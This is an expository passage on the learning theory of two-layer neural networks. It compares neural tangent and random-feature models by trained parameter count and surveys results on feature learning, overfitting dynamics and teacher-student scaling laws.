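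The formula leaves out two terms. One is the network's output before training, which we can make zero by starting with pairs of neurons with the same first-layer weights and opposite output weights. The other comes from changes in the output weights and is a random-feature model with N weights. At d = 100 it would add only 1 per cent to the parameter count, and Misiakiewicz and Montanari note that its effect is negligible in high dimension.

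The expansion describes real training only if the network fits the data before its weights move far. This happens in very wide networks with a suitable starting scale, because each neuron then needs to contribute only a small part of the change in the network's output.

### One polynomial degree higher

Ghorbani and colleagues prove a theorem for this model that matches their theorem for random features. Let R_NT(f*, W) be its approximation error on the target f*, with inputs and starting weights uniform on their spheres. For any ε > 0, two statements hold with probability approaching 1 as d grows:

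- (a) If N grows more slowly than d^(ℓ+1), then R_NT(f*, W) lies within ε‖f*‖‖f_>ℓ+1‖ of R_NT(f_≤ℓ+1, W) + ‖f_>ℓ+1‖².
- (b) If N grows faster than d^ℓ, then R_NT(f_≤ℓ+1, W) is at most ε‖f_≤ℓ+1‖².

When N is between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), the model captures everything up to degree ℓ + 1 and nothing above it, whereas random features with the same number of neurons capture only up to degree ℓ.

The activation function must stay the same as d grows, and its derivative must not grow too fast. Part (a) also needs a technical condition on the high-degree coefficients of σ′, which all common activation functions satisfy. For part (b), σ must have nonzero Hermite coefficients up to degree ℓ + 1. The plain ReLU again fails at degree 3, because x_j σ′(w·x) is x_j/2 plus an even function and so has no cubic part.

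We can see where the extra degree comes from in the quadratic case. The quadratic part of neuron i's output is, up to a constant, w_i·x times another linear function. Training changes the other function but leaves w_i·x fixed. If N is below d, some directions are perpendicular to every w_i, and the model has no quadratic part along them. With 50 neurons in 100 dimensions, these directions form a 50-dimensional space, and the model misses about a quarter of the target we used before (the sum of the squares of half the coordinates minus the sum of the squares of the other half). With 100 neurons, the w_i span the whole space, and the model can fit every quadratic function. A random-feature model needs on the order of d² neurons to do this, because training changes neither factor.

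Those 100 neurons have 10,000 trained weights, about twice the 5,049 quadratic components, because the product (w_1·x)(w_2·x) can come from either neuron 1 or neuron 2. The count p = Nd therefore has the right order of magnitude but is a little too high.

### Equal parameters, equal staircase

If N lies between d^ℓ and d^(ℓ+1), then p = Nd lies between d^(ℓ+1) and d^(ℓ+2), and the model captures degree ℓ + 1, as does a random-feature model with p in that range. The two models' error curves therefore form the same staircase when plotted against log p / log d, but are one step apart when plotted against the number of neurons.

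The table compares the models at d = 100 on the target that is 40 per cent linear, 40 per cent quadratic, 10 per cent cubic and 10 per cent quartic. The errors are the large-d limits.

| Model | Neurons N | Trained weights p | Degrees captured | Approximation error | Multiplications per prediction |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Random features | 1,000 | 1,000 | 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 100,000 |
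| Neural tangent | 10 | 1,000 | 0 and 1 | 0.6 | 2,000 |
| Random features | 100,000 | 100,000 | 0 to 2 | 0.2 | 10,000,000 |
| Neural tangent | 1,000 | 100,000 | 0 to 2 | 0.2 | 200,000 |

The two models' errors differ by a factor of three when each has 1,000 neurons. They have the same error when they have equal numbers of trained weights, even though one then has a hundred times as many neurons. I think this is the theory's strongest evidence that the representation rule should count trained parameters rather than neurons.

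With the plain ReLU, ten neurons can approximate any linear function b·x of 100 inputs if we set every b_i to 2b/N. About half the neurons are active at any input, so the output is close to b·x, and the average relative error is at most 1/N, or 0.1. For 1,000 random ReLU features, the corresponding bound from earlier, B_1/(s_1 N), is 0.2. The two bounds have the same order at the same p.

At d = 100, the limits are less reliable for the model with 100,000 trained weights. There are 171,600 cubic components, so based on dimensions alone the model could capture up to 58 per cent of a cubic target, but in the limit it captures none.

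At equal p, the neural tangent model also needs much less computation than the random-feature model for the same approximation error. A random-feature model takes about pd multiplications per prediction, because each trained weight needs its own neuron with d frozen weights. In the neural tangent model, d trained weights share one neuron, so a prediction takes about 2p multiplications. Misiakiewicz and Montanari find that the computation for a training step also differs by a factor of order d.

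### Simulations with a quadratic and a cubic target

Ghorbani and colleagues fitted the neural tangent model by least squares at d = 30 and d = 50, with the same shifted ReLU and noise-free samples as in their random-feature experiments. On the quadratic target, the neural tangent model beat a constant predictor, which random features had not done, and its test error appeared to fall towards zero as the number of samples n increased. On the cubic target Σ_i (x_i³ − 3x_i), it did no better than a constant predictor.

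The theorem predicts this pattern when N is between d and d². The cubic failure is weaker evidence than the quadratic success, because learning a cubic target also takes on the order of d³ samples (27,000 at d = 30 and 125,000 at d = 50), and too few samples would produce the same failure as too few neurons.

The test error also had a peak, near n = Nd rather than near n = N as with random features. The fitting rule therefore also seems to depend on the number of trained weights.

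### When the tangent model can fit n labels

A proof that Nd is the right threshold came later. Montanari and Zhong (2022), in *The Interpolation Phase Transition in Neural Networks*, show that the neural tangent model can fit any n labels, with probability approaching 1, once

Nd/(log Nd)^C ≥ n

for some constant C. Fitting arbitrary labels is impossible when Nd is below n, so the threshold is exact up to the logarithmic factor. Their inputs are uniform on the sphere, and n may be any power of d that is not close to a whole power from the second upwards. At d = 500, eight neurons have 4,000 trained weights, so by this count a few more than eight should be able to fit 4,000 arbitrary labels.

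The result also holds for ordinary two-layer networks. Two neurons with weights w + εb and w − εb and large, opposite output weights approximate (b·x)σ′(w·x) as closely as we like if ε is small enough. A network with 2N neurons can therefore fit the same labels to any accuracy.

Under the same condition on Nd, the model's test error is close to that of its infinitely wide limit, for every ridge penalty including zero. The difference is at most of order

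(‖f*‖² + τ²) √(n/(Nd)),

again up to logarithms, where τ² is the noise variance. As with random features, the limit behaves like polynomial regression with a built-in penalty.

The proof for the kernel matrix shows why the number of neurons needed depends on d. This n × n matrix is an average of N independent random matrices, one per neuron. A random-feature neuron contributes a rank-one matrix, with all its weight on a single direction in the space of the n examples. A neural tangent neuron spreads about the same total weight over d directions, so when n exceeds d, the largest eigenvalue of its matrix is smaller by a factor of order d. The average therefore gets close to its expected value with about n/d neurons, while random features need about n.

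Montanari and Zhong illustrated the theorem at d = 20 with the plain ReLU and noisy labels. Their target was 40 per cent linear, 40 per cent quadratic and 20 per cent quartic. The training error fell sharply to zero as Nd passed n, and the test error peaked there. With n fixed at 46, 444 or 4,304, the test error then fell to the infinitely wide model's value as N grew further. The test error also looked symmetric in n and Nd, as it was in n and N for random features, though their theorem covers only the case where Nd is larger than n.

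A second experiment used a linear target with mean square 1, noise of variance 0.25, d = 500 and n = 4,000. The network had between 10 and 1,000 neurons, or 5,000 to 500,000 trained weights. Its test error closely matched that of linear ridge regression on the 500 inputs with the predicted penalty. For a wide ReLU model that fits every noisy label, the formula gives an error of about 0.043, compared with about 0.036 for ordinary least squares on the inputs, so the warning about overfitting is wrong here too.

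The bound on the difference is too loose to guarantee this match. At N = 1,000, the bound is about 0.11 even without the logarithms, more than twice the error. Montanari and Zhong leave a sharper bound to future work, so the evidence for close agreement at realistic sizes comes from the simulations.

*Deep learning*, a 2021 survey, also describes the two models as generalising very similarly when p is the same. The theorems behind this comparison assume inputs that vary equally in every direction. The two models may no longer match on inputs that vary much more in a few directions, like those that Ghorbani and colleagues studied. If the target depends on only 16 of 1,024 directions, most of a neuron's 1,024 trained weights act on irrelevant directions, so random features may use their trained weights more efficiently.

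### Training one layer or the other

*Generalization of Two-Layer Neural Networks* (Ba, Erdogdu and colleagues, 2020) contains an apparent exception to the parameter count. It calculates the test error of two-layer networks trained without a penalty as N, n and d grow in proportion, for Gaussian inputs and a noisy linear target. The error peaked at N = n when only the output layer was trained, but did not depend on N when only the first layer was trained.

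The first-layer result covers two scales of starting weights. With large starting weights, each weight moves very little relative to its starting value, and the network behaves like a neural tangent model. The parameter count explains the flat curve in this case. With n = 1,000 and d = 500, widths from 200 to 2,000 give between 100,000 and a million trained weights, or 100 to 1,000 per example. The threshold Nd = n is at N = 2, far below these widths. Ba and colleagues point out that Nd is much larger than n in their setting and that a peak could lie at widths too small for their analysis.

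With very small starting weights, the raw count of trained weights overstates the effective number of parameters. A smooth activation function is nearly linear close to zero, so the trained network is approximately a linear function of the input. It has Nd trained weights but only d independent coefficients. Its error equals that of ordinary least squares on the raw inputs, with a peak at d = n. For n = 1,000 and d = 950, the noise adds 19 times its own variance to the test error, whether the network has 200 neurons or 2,000. The effective number of parameters is 950, although even the smaller network trains 190,000 weights. The large starting weights avoid this peak because the nonlinear part of the activation function again acts as a built-in penalty.

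These formulas require a smooth activation function and a linear target. Ba and colleagues saw the same contrast in simulations with ReLU networks and labels from another two-layer network. A peak in N appeared only when they trained the output layer.

Even when p/n is large, the test-error curve may not be flat. *The Neural Tangent Kernel in High Dimensions* (2020) analyses the tangent kernel with N, n and d in proportion, and finds settings in which an intermediate width gives the lowest test error, a pattern named "triple descent" in the paper's subtitle. The count Nd locates the point where exact fitting begins, but test error can rise again beyond it.

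### Finite-width effects at small sample sizes

Experiments on fully trained networks challenge the count more seriously. In *The Onset of Variance-Limited Behavior for Networks*, Atanasov, Bordelon and colleagues (2022) asked how many examples it takes before a finite network predicts noticeably worse than an infinitely wide one. Counting parameters suggests that this should happen when n approaches p, but they found that it happens when n is on the order of √N.

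They trained ReLU networks, mostly with three layers of weights, on noise-free polynomial targets of degree 1 to 4 that depend on a single direction in 10 dimensions. Widths ranged from 30 to 2,150 and sample sizes from 30 to about 10,000. For each setting, they trained 400 networks, one for each pairing of 20 training sets with 20 random starts, and averaged the predictions of the 20 networks that shared a training set. The error that this averaging removes comes from the random start. They defined the onset as the sample size at which this error makes up half of the test error.

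A three-layer network of width N = 1,000 has about a million weights, but √N is only about 32. Even allowing for an unknown constant factor, the onset comes far earlier than we would expect from the parameter count.

Atanasov and colleagues attribute this to variance. A finite network's kernel fluctuates randomly around its infinite-width limit with a variance of order 1/N, which adds an error of order 1/N to the predictions. For these targets, the infinitely wide network's own error falls as 1/n², so the two errors are equal when n is about √N. More generally, if the infinite-width error falls as n^(−β), they are equal when n is about N^(1/β). At N = 1,000, ignoring constants, that is about 32 examples for β = 2, a thousand for β = 1 and a million for β = 1/2. Atanasov and colleagues expect β to be below 2 for many realistic tasks.

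This does not contradict Montanari and Zhong, whose theorem bounds the difference between the two errors relative to the size of the labels. An extra error of 0.001 is negligible on that scale, but it doubles the finite network's total error if the infinitely wide network's error is also 0.001. The noise and the unlearned quartic part in Montanari and Zhong's first experiment would hide such a small difference. The two theorems about how many random features match a kernel method differed in a similar way.

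The experiments weaken the case for using p as a universal unit. In a two-layer network with d fixed, p is proportional to N, so fluctuations of order 1/N are also of order 1/p. In a three-layer network, p is about N², but the fluctuations still shrink only as 1/N. The network's closeness to its infinite-width limit therefore depends on the number of neurons per layer. Quadrupling the number of weights doubles N, which only halves the extra error.

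Averaging several networks reduces this error, and so does letting the weights move further. Atanasov and colleagues controlled the movement by rescaling the network's output. Networks whose weights moved further reached the onset at larger sample sizes, and over an intermediate range of n they predicted better than the infinitely wide tangent kernel. With enough data, they also predicted worse than the kernel. In residual networks trained to separate animals from vehicles in CIFAR-10 images, more movement again gave lower error, and averaging reduced the error most when the weights had moved least.

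## What changes when the network learns its first layer?

The first-layer weights barely move in the neural tangent model, but in ordinary training they can turn towards the directions the target depends on, a process called feature learning. A fully trained network and the neural tangent model both have about Nd trained weights, so the parameter count cannot explain any difference between them.

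### A target made of one neuron

Suppose the target is itself a neuron, f*(x) = σ(w*·x), with an unknown weight vector w*. A network that trains its first layer can represent this target exactly with one neuron. For the two linearised models, Ghorbani and colleagues obtain the error from their staircase theorems. It is the share of σ that lies above the highest degree the model captures. For the ReLU with a shift of 0.5, the shares we calculated earlier give these limits for large d:

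| Neurons N | Error of random features | Error of the neural tangent model |
| --- | --- | --- |
| between d and d² | 0.44 | 0.08 |
| between d² and d³ | 0.08 | 0.05 |
| between d³ and d⁴ | 0.05 | 0.03 |

At d = 100, a random-feature model with 100,000 neurons would therefore still have an error of about 0.08, while one trained neuron with 101 weights can have zero error. Both linearised models do fairly well because most of this target is linear or quadratic, but neither reaches zero error if its size grows only as a fixed power of d.

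The comparison matters little unless training can find w*. Ghorbani and colleagues cite an earlier proof by Mei, Bai and Montanari that gradient descent on a single neuron learns such a target efficiently. For smooth targets that depend on a few directions, a fixed number of well-chosen neurons is again enough for any given accuracy, but Ghorbani and colleagues knew of no general proof that gradient descent finds those neurons.

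Yehudai and Shamir (2019), in *On the Power and Limitations of Random Features for Understanding Neural Networks*, proved a much larger separation. Their inputs are Gaussian, and their target is a ReLU neuron max(w*·x + b*, 0) with a weight vector of length d³ and a bias of at most about 6d⁴. If N random features bring the mean squared error down to 1/50, then N times the largest output weight must be at least

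e^(cd) / (200d⁴)

for some constant c > 0. Either the number of features or the size of the output weights must therefore grow exponentially with d. The features can be almost any functions of random projections of the input, including the outputs of deep random networks. A variant of the theorem covers kernel methods and neural tangent features too, but it guarantees only that some direction w* is hard, not that every direction is.

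The proof combines about 6d² ReLU neurons that share one direction but have different biases, so that they form a zigzag wave. When the wave's direction is random, its average squared correlation with any function chosen in advance is exponentially small in d, so features with moderate output weights cannot approximate the wave. If they could approximate every neuron in the wave, they could approximate the wave as well, so they must fail to approximate at least one of those neurons.

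This exponential requirement is compatible with the staircase, where a power of d is enough for an error of 0.05, because the two results concern very different levels of accuracy. With weights of length d³, the neuron's output has a variance of order d⁶, or about 10¹² at d = 100, unless the bias almost switches the neuron off. An error of 1/50 is then less than a trillionth of the variance. The part of a ReLU above degree ℓ shrinks only about as fast as ℓ^(−3/2), so this accuracy requires an extremely high degree ℓ, and the number of neurons grows as d^ℓ. The staircase is the more useful guide for an error of a few per cent.

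Yehudai and Shamir conjecture that the restriction on the output weights is unnecessary. If they are right, the number of features would have to be exponential whatever the output weights are.

### Quadratic targets under three kinds of training

A single neuron is an extreme case. Ghorbani, Mei and colleagues (2019), in *Limitations of Lazy Training of Two-layers Neural Networks*, study a family of targets that runs from one important direction to many equally important ones. The inputs are Gaussian, the activation function is quadratic, and the target is

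f*(x) = λ_1 (v_1·x)² + … + λ_d (v_d·x)² + constant,

where the v_i are perpendicular directions of length 1. The constant makes the average of f* zero, and the numbers λ_i, which are not negative, measure how much each direction matters.

They calculate the approximation error when N and d grow in a fixed ratio ρ = N/d. Let r = (Σλ_i)²/(d Σλ_i²). This number is 1 when all directions matter equally and 1/d when only one matters. The errors are:

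- for random features, 1 − rρ/(1 + ρ);
- for the neural tangent model, (1 − ρ)² + rρ(1 − ρ) when ρ is below 1, and zero otherwise;
- for the fully trained network, the share of Σλ_i² that lies outside the N largest values of λ_i.

In their simulations, d is 450 and the λ_i come from an exponential distribution, so r is about one half. The formulas then give:

| Neurons N | Random features | Neural tangent | Fully trained |
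| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 45 | 0.95 | 0.86 | 0.40 |
| 225 | 0.83 | 0.38 | 0.03 |
| 450 | 0.75 | 0 | 0 |
| 4,500 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |

The "fully trained" network in this analysis keeps its output weights at 1 and trains the whole first layer. With 45 neurons, it and the neural tangent model each have 20,250 trained first-layer weights, but the network captures 60 per cent of the target and the neural tangent model captures 14 per cent. The neural tangent model can fit the target only along 45 random directions, whereas training turns the network's neurons towards the 45 directions with the largest λ_i.

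Training the first layer changes what the representation rule means. In a linear model, the functions that p weights can produce form a flat space of at most p dimensions, whose position does not depend on the target. At d = 450 a quadratic target has 101,475 components (on Gaussian inputs the squares do not add up to a constant), so a flat space of about 20,000 dimensions typically misses most of it. The functions that a fully trained network can produce also take about Nd numbers to describe, but they form a curved set, and training can move to the part of that set nearest the target. The parameter count still limits how many different functions the network can represent exactly, but it no longer determines how close the network can get to a given target.

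The advantage of training the first layer disappears when all the λ_i are equal, because the target then depends only on the length of the input. With 45 neurons, the neural tangent model and the trained network both have an error of 0.90. Random features have an error of 0.91 with only 45 trained weights, because all directions are equally good. When only one λ_i is nonzero, one trained neuron is enough, but with 45 neurons the neural tangent model still has an error of 0.81 and random features have an error of almost 1.

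All three formulas are theorems. For the trained network, Ghorbani and colleagues prove that stochastic gradient descent with very small steps reaches the best possible error from a random start. Although the problem is not convex, every point where the slope is zero is either a global minimum or a saddle with a downhill direction. Each training example is used only once, so the theorem covers approximation error, not overfitting. The simulations also used a lot of data, with 200,000 steps of 100 examples each, or about a thousand examples per trained weight at N = 45. The measured errors agreed very well with the formulas.

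With at least d neurons, the neural tangent model also fits every quadratic target, so this separation ends at N = d. Ghorbani and colleagues expect trained networks to keep their advantage on higher-degree targets. They find the same ordering for a classification task in which two Gaussian classes have the same centre but different shapes, though they do not prove that training finds the best network there.

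### Frozen weights that point the right way

The first layer needs good directions, but they do not have to come from training. In the same quadratic problem, if we draw the frozen weights with more variance along the directions that matter, in proportion to the λ_i, the error of random features with r = 1/2 becomes 1/(1 + 2ρ). With the same number of trained weights as before, the error falls from 0.75 to 0.33 at N = 450, and from 0.55 to 0.05 at N = 4,500.

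In the earlier experiment on a sum of cubic functions, Ghorbani and colleagues got a similar improvement by pointing the frozen neurons along the coordinate axes. So freezing the first layer does not in itself make random features fail on these targets.

If a quadratic target depends on only 10 of 100 directions, a statistician who knows those directions can draw the random weights within them. This reduces the number of components to learn from about 5,000 to about 55. When nobody knows the directions in advance, training the first layer is a way to learn them from the data.

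### Fitting the noise takes time

With limited data, a trainable first layer has a cost, because its Nd weights can also fit noise. Montanari and Urbani (2025), in *Dynamical Decoupling of Generalization and Overfitting in Large Two-Layer Networks*, ask when this happens. They train both layers by gradient descent with very small steps, using the same n examples throughout. The inputs are Gaussian, and the labels are a function of a single direction, y = φ(u·x) + noise. The network is

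f(x) = (a_1 σ(w_1·x) + … + a_N σ(w_N·x)) / N,

with first-layer weight vectors of length 1. They let n, d and N grow while the ratio n/(Nd) stays fixed. In their main example the ratio is 0.3, so the network has more than three trained weights per example and can fit the noise completely.

If every output weight a_i starts at a constant size that doesn't depend on N, training goes through three stages:

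| Training time | Size of output weights | Training error | Test error |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| of order 1 | of order 1 | falls together with the test error | falls, in the simplest case to the noise level |
| between 1 and N | grows, but stays well below √N | falls slowly | changes little |
| of order N or more | of order √N | falls to zero | rises to that of a kernel method |

The neurons align with u in the first stage. The generalisation gap is negligible at that point, although the network has more parameters than examples.

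A theorem Peter Bartlett proved in 1996 helps explain the delay. It limits how closely such a network can match pure noise on n examples: up to a constant, the bound is the average size of the output weights times √(d/n). When n is proportional to Nd, this bound is proportional to the average output weight divided by √N. To fit noise of a given strength, the output weights must therefore grow to order √N, which makes them about ten times larger with 10,000 neurons than with 100. This growth is slow, and in Montanari and Urbani's analysis it takes a time of order N. Even when n/(Nd) is small enough for the network to fit the noise, it does so only after training for that long.

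As the network fits the noise, the alignment of each neuron with u falls to order 1/√N, so the network loses what it had learned. Montanari and Urbani call this feature unlearning. The final network predicts like a kernel method whose kernel does not depend on the data. In their limit, n is far below d², so such a method can learn only the linear part of the target. In one of their examples, about 16 per cent of the target is cubic and the rest is linear. Their approximate formula gives a final error between 0.16 and 0.20, excluding the noise in the fresh labels, whereas the network has almost no error at the end of the first stage. Overfitting therefore removes roughly all of the advantage this network had gained over a kernel method.

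If the output weights start at order √N, the network instead quickly finds the best linear predictor, as in the neural tangent model. Its first-layer weights then move perpendicular to u while it fits the noise, so it never learns the useful direction. This network has the same architecture, data and number of parameters as the one with small starting weights, and their final predictions are about equally good. But only the network with small starting weights passes through a stage with low test error, where we could stop training.

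Wide random-feature models can fit noise with little harm, but this network overfits if training continues to zero training error. Early stopping prevents this, and it becomes easier as the network grows because, with n/(Nd) fixed, a wider network takes longer to start overfitting.

Most of this account comes from dynamical mean-field theory, a method of statistical physics. Montanari and Urbani replace the network's errors on the training examples with Gaussian random functions that have the same means and covariances, then solve equations for the average behaviour. Simulations of actual two-layer networks with d = 200 agreed well with the solution. The rigorous results are more limited. Montanari and Urbani prove that, with a bounded activation function, the generalisation gap stays small until a time of order N^(1/4), much earlier than N. They also prove that the network follows the simplified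 equations of the first stage for a time that grows like a power of log N. The later rise in test error and the loss of features remain unproved.

The target is also favourable, with a single direction that has a linear effect on the label, so training can find it quickly. Montanari and Urbani expect similar behaviour with several directions, but finding some of them may take time that grows with log d. They leave that case to future work.

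### Targets with as many unknowns as the network

A target with one hidden direction has about d unknowns, far fewer than the network's Nd weights, so it is unsurprising that the network could learn it with n below Nd. Comparing n with p matters more when the target has as many unknowns as the network.

Physicists study this case with a teacher network, which has random weights and produces the labels, and a student network with the same architecture, which learns from those labels. Pérez Ortiz, Nwemadji and colleagues (2025), in *Generalization performance of narrow one-hidden layer networks in the teacher-student setting*, analyse networks with many neurons but far more inputs. The student already has the correct output weights and trains only its Nd first-layer weights.

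With little data, the student's neurons don't match individual teacher neurons. Once n is large enough, on a scale proportional to Nd, each student neuron aligns with one teacher neuron, which physicists call specialisation. Without label noise, the smallest error any method could achieve reaches zero at n = Nd, where there are as many equations as unknowns. Here that equality marks the point where the data determine the target, rather than the point where a model can fit any labels.

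Gradient descent needs more data than this. In simulations with 10 neurons and 500 inputs, the student had 5,000 weights. Starting from random weights, gradient descent reached the specialised solution at about 2.3 examples per weight (11,500 examples) for the ReLU and 2.5 (12,500 examples) for an S-shaped activation function. With fewer examples, it ended in what Pérez Ortiz and colleagues call a memorisation state, where students that start from different random weights end up with correlated neurons, but those neurons have no relation to the teacher's.

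Pérez Ortiz and colleagues also trained students with Langevin dynamics, which adds random noise to each step of gradient descent. At some sample sizes, students that started near the teacher's weights stayed at the specialised solution, while students with random starts failed to find it. So a good solution exists at these sample sizes, but training from a random start does not reach it. The evidence is less clear at small sample sizes, where some runs from near the teacher had a lower error than the theoretical optimum. The team attributes this to the favourable start and to runs that were too short to reach equilibrium.

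Even the larger requirement is small compared with what random features need. At d = 500 there are about 125,000 quadratic components, so a random-feature model of any width would learn little more than the linear part of the target from 12,500 examples. For a teacher with plain ReLU neurons, the error would be about 0.27 in the large-d limit.

The theory uses the replica method, which is not a proof, and the simulations use one data set per setting. The theory also predicts that the best penalty on the weights can jump as n grows. With too little data for specialisation, a strong penalty is better because it keeps the student out of the memorisation state, so a penalty tuned on a small sample may be poor for a larger one.

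### A random-feature model with three times the weights

*Statistical physics of deep learning* (Barbier, Camilli and colleagues, 2025) extends the analysis to wider networks, with N proportional to d and n proportional to d². It compares a teacher's best possible student with random features. At d = 150 and N = 75, the student has 11,325 weights. The random-feature model has 33,750 trained weights, about three times as many, and a ridge penalty chosen by cross-validation, but its test error is still higher than the student's for both ReLU and tanh activations.

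This shows that the two kinds of model are not equivalent even when they have the same number of trained weights and n is close to p. However, Barbier and colleagues computed the student's error by averaging over plausible weights, using a sampling method that started near the teacher, rather than by ordinary training. The comparison therefore concerns what can be learned from the data in principle, and doesn't show whether a standard algorithm would learn it.

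According to their theory, the student has an advantage over a kernel method even before its neurons specialise. Below a critical ratio of n to d², the student learns the linear part of the target and a quadratic approximation to the rest. A kernel method treats all the quadratic components as separate unknowns, whereas the student exploits the fact that the teacher has only N neurons. Above the critical ratio, student neurons begin to align with teacher neurons, starting with those with the largest output weights. In networks with more hidden layers, the layers nearest the input specialise first, and deeper targets need more data.

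Whether training can reach this second phase depends on the target. Barbier and colleagues found that when the teacher's output weights take only a few distinct values, the algorithms they tested, including the widely used optimiser Adam, got stuck at solutions without specialisation. They argue that for many targets the time to escape grows exponentially with d. Training may therefore take too long to be practical even when the sample size is sufficient in principle.

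Large language models may operate in a similar regime, since compute-optimal training increases parameters and training tokens in equal proportion. This keeps the ratio of tokens to parameters, n/p, constant but does not make it equal to 1. Tokens of text are also not independent examples labeled by a random teacher. The analogy is a reason to study the regime, but it does not provide a threshold for language models.

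### How wide should the trained layer be?

The neurons of the teachers so far mostly had comparable importance. In *Sharp feature-learning transitions and Bayes-optimal neural scaling laws in extensive-width networks*, Nguyen and Barbier (2026) consider a teacher with K neurons whose output weights fall as a power law, v_i ∝ i^(−β), with β above 1/2. K is again proportional to d, and the labels contain noise of variance Δ. If ε is the best achievable test error, then neuron i of the teacher is learnable when

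(n/d) v_i² / (Δ + ε)

exceeds a threshold that depends on the activation function. The numerator grows with the amount of data per input dimension and with the importance of the neuron. The denominator is the noise plus the part of the target that remains unlearned, which again acts like noise.

As n grows, the teacher's neurons become learnable one after another. Let k_c be the number that are learnable at a given n. Each has d unknown coordinates, and estimating them from n noisy examples adds an error of order d/n. For these teachers, the unlearned neurons contribute at most a similar amount, so the best achievable error is of order

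k_c d/n.

This resembles the error of least squares with k_c d parameters. The relevant number of parameters is the number that the data can determine, not the total in the student or the teacher.

The difference can be large. In one set of simulations, K = 100, d = 200 and β = 1, so the teacher has 20,000 first-layer weights. For this β, the theory predicts that the number of neurons learned, k_c, is of order √(n/d) for n examples. With 40,000 examples, or two per weight, that is about 14 neurons, ignoring constants. Learning all 100 takes well over K²d = 2,000,000 examples, or a hundred per weight. Up to that point, halving the error takes four times as much data. Beyond it, the error falls as 1/n, so halving it takes twice as much.

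Nguyen and Barbier then trained students of different widths with Adam for 10,000 passes through the data. At two examples per weight, a student with fewer than 100 neurons predicted better than one with the teacher's full width. The full-width student overfitted even though it had the right architecture and fewer weights than examples. Below the critical width, the error fell roughly as N^(1−2β), or as 1/N for β = 1. Above it, the error rose because the remaining teacher neurons were too weak to learn and the extra student neurons fitted noise instead. For students with widths near k_c, the error scaled with n at close to the best possible rate.

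Widening a random-feature model far beyond n has the opposite effect. An extra frozen neuron mainly brings the random kernel closer to its limit, whereas an extra trained neuron adds d weights that can align with accidental patterns in the sample. A version of the overfitting warning therefore holds for these students, but the number of weights should stay below k_c d instead of n. Stopping training earlier might be an alternative to using a narrower network, since Montanari and Urbani found that large networks fit noise late in training.

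The formulas come from a heuristic argument that compares the problem with and without one neuron of the teacher. Nguyen and Barbier prove one of its assumptions only for teachers with equal output weights. The predictions agreed with numerical sampling at d = 200, though the sampler started with the learnable neurons at the teacher's values. The experiments with Adam did not start there, so they are better evidence that ordinary training can follow these scaling laws. The one-layer analysis covers activation functions without a quadratic part, such as tanh, and excludes the ReLU.

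A related calculation covers teachers with two hidden layers, whose widths K_1 and K_2 are both proportional to d. According to this calculation, no neuron in either layer can be learned until n is of order K_1 d, the number of weights in the first layer. When n is much larger than that, the best possible error is of order K_1 d/n, whatever the output weights are.
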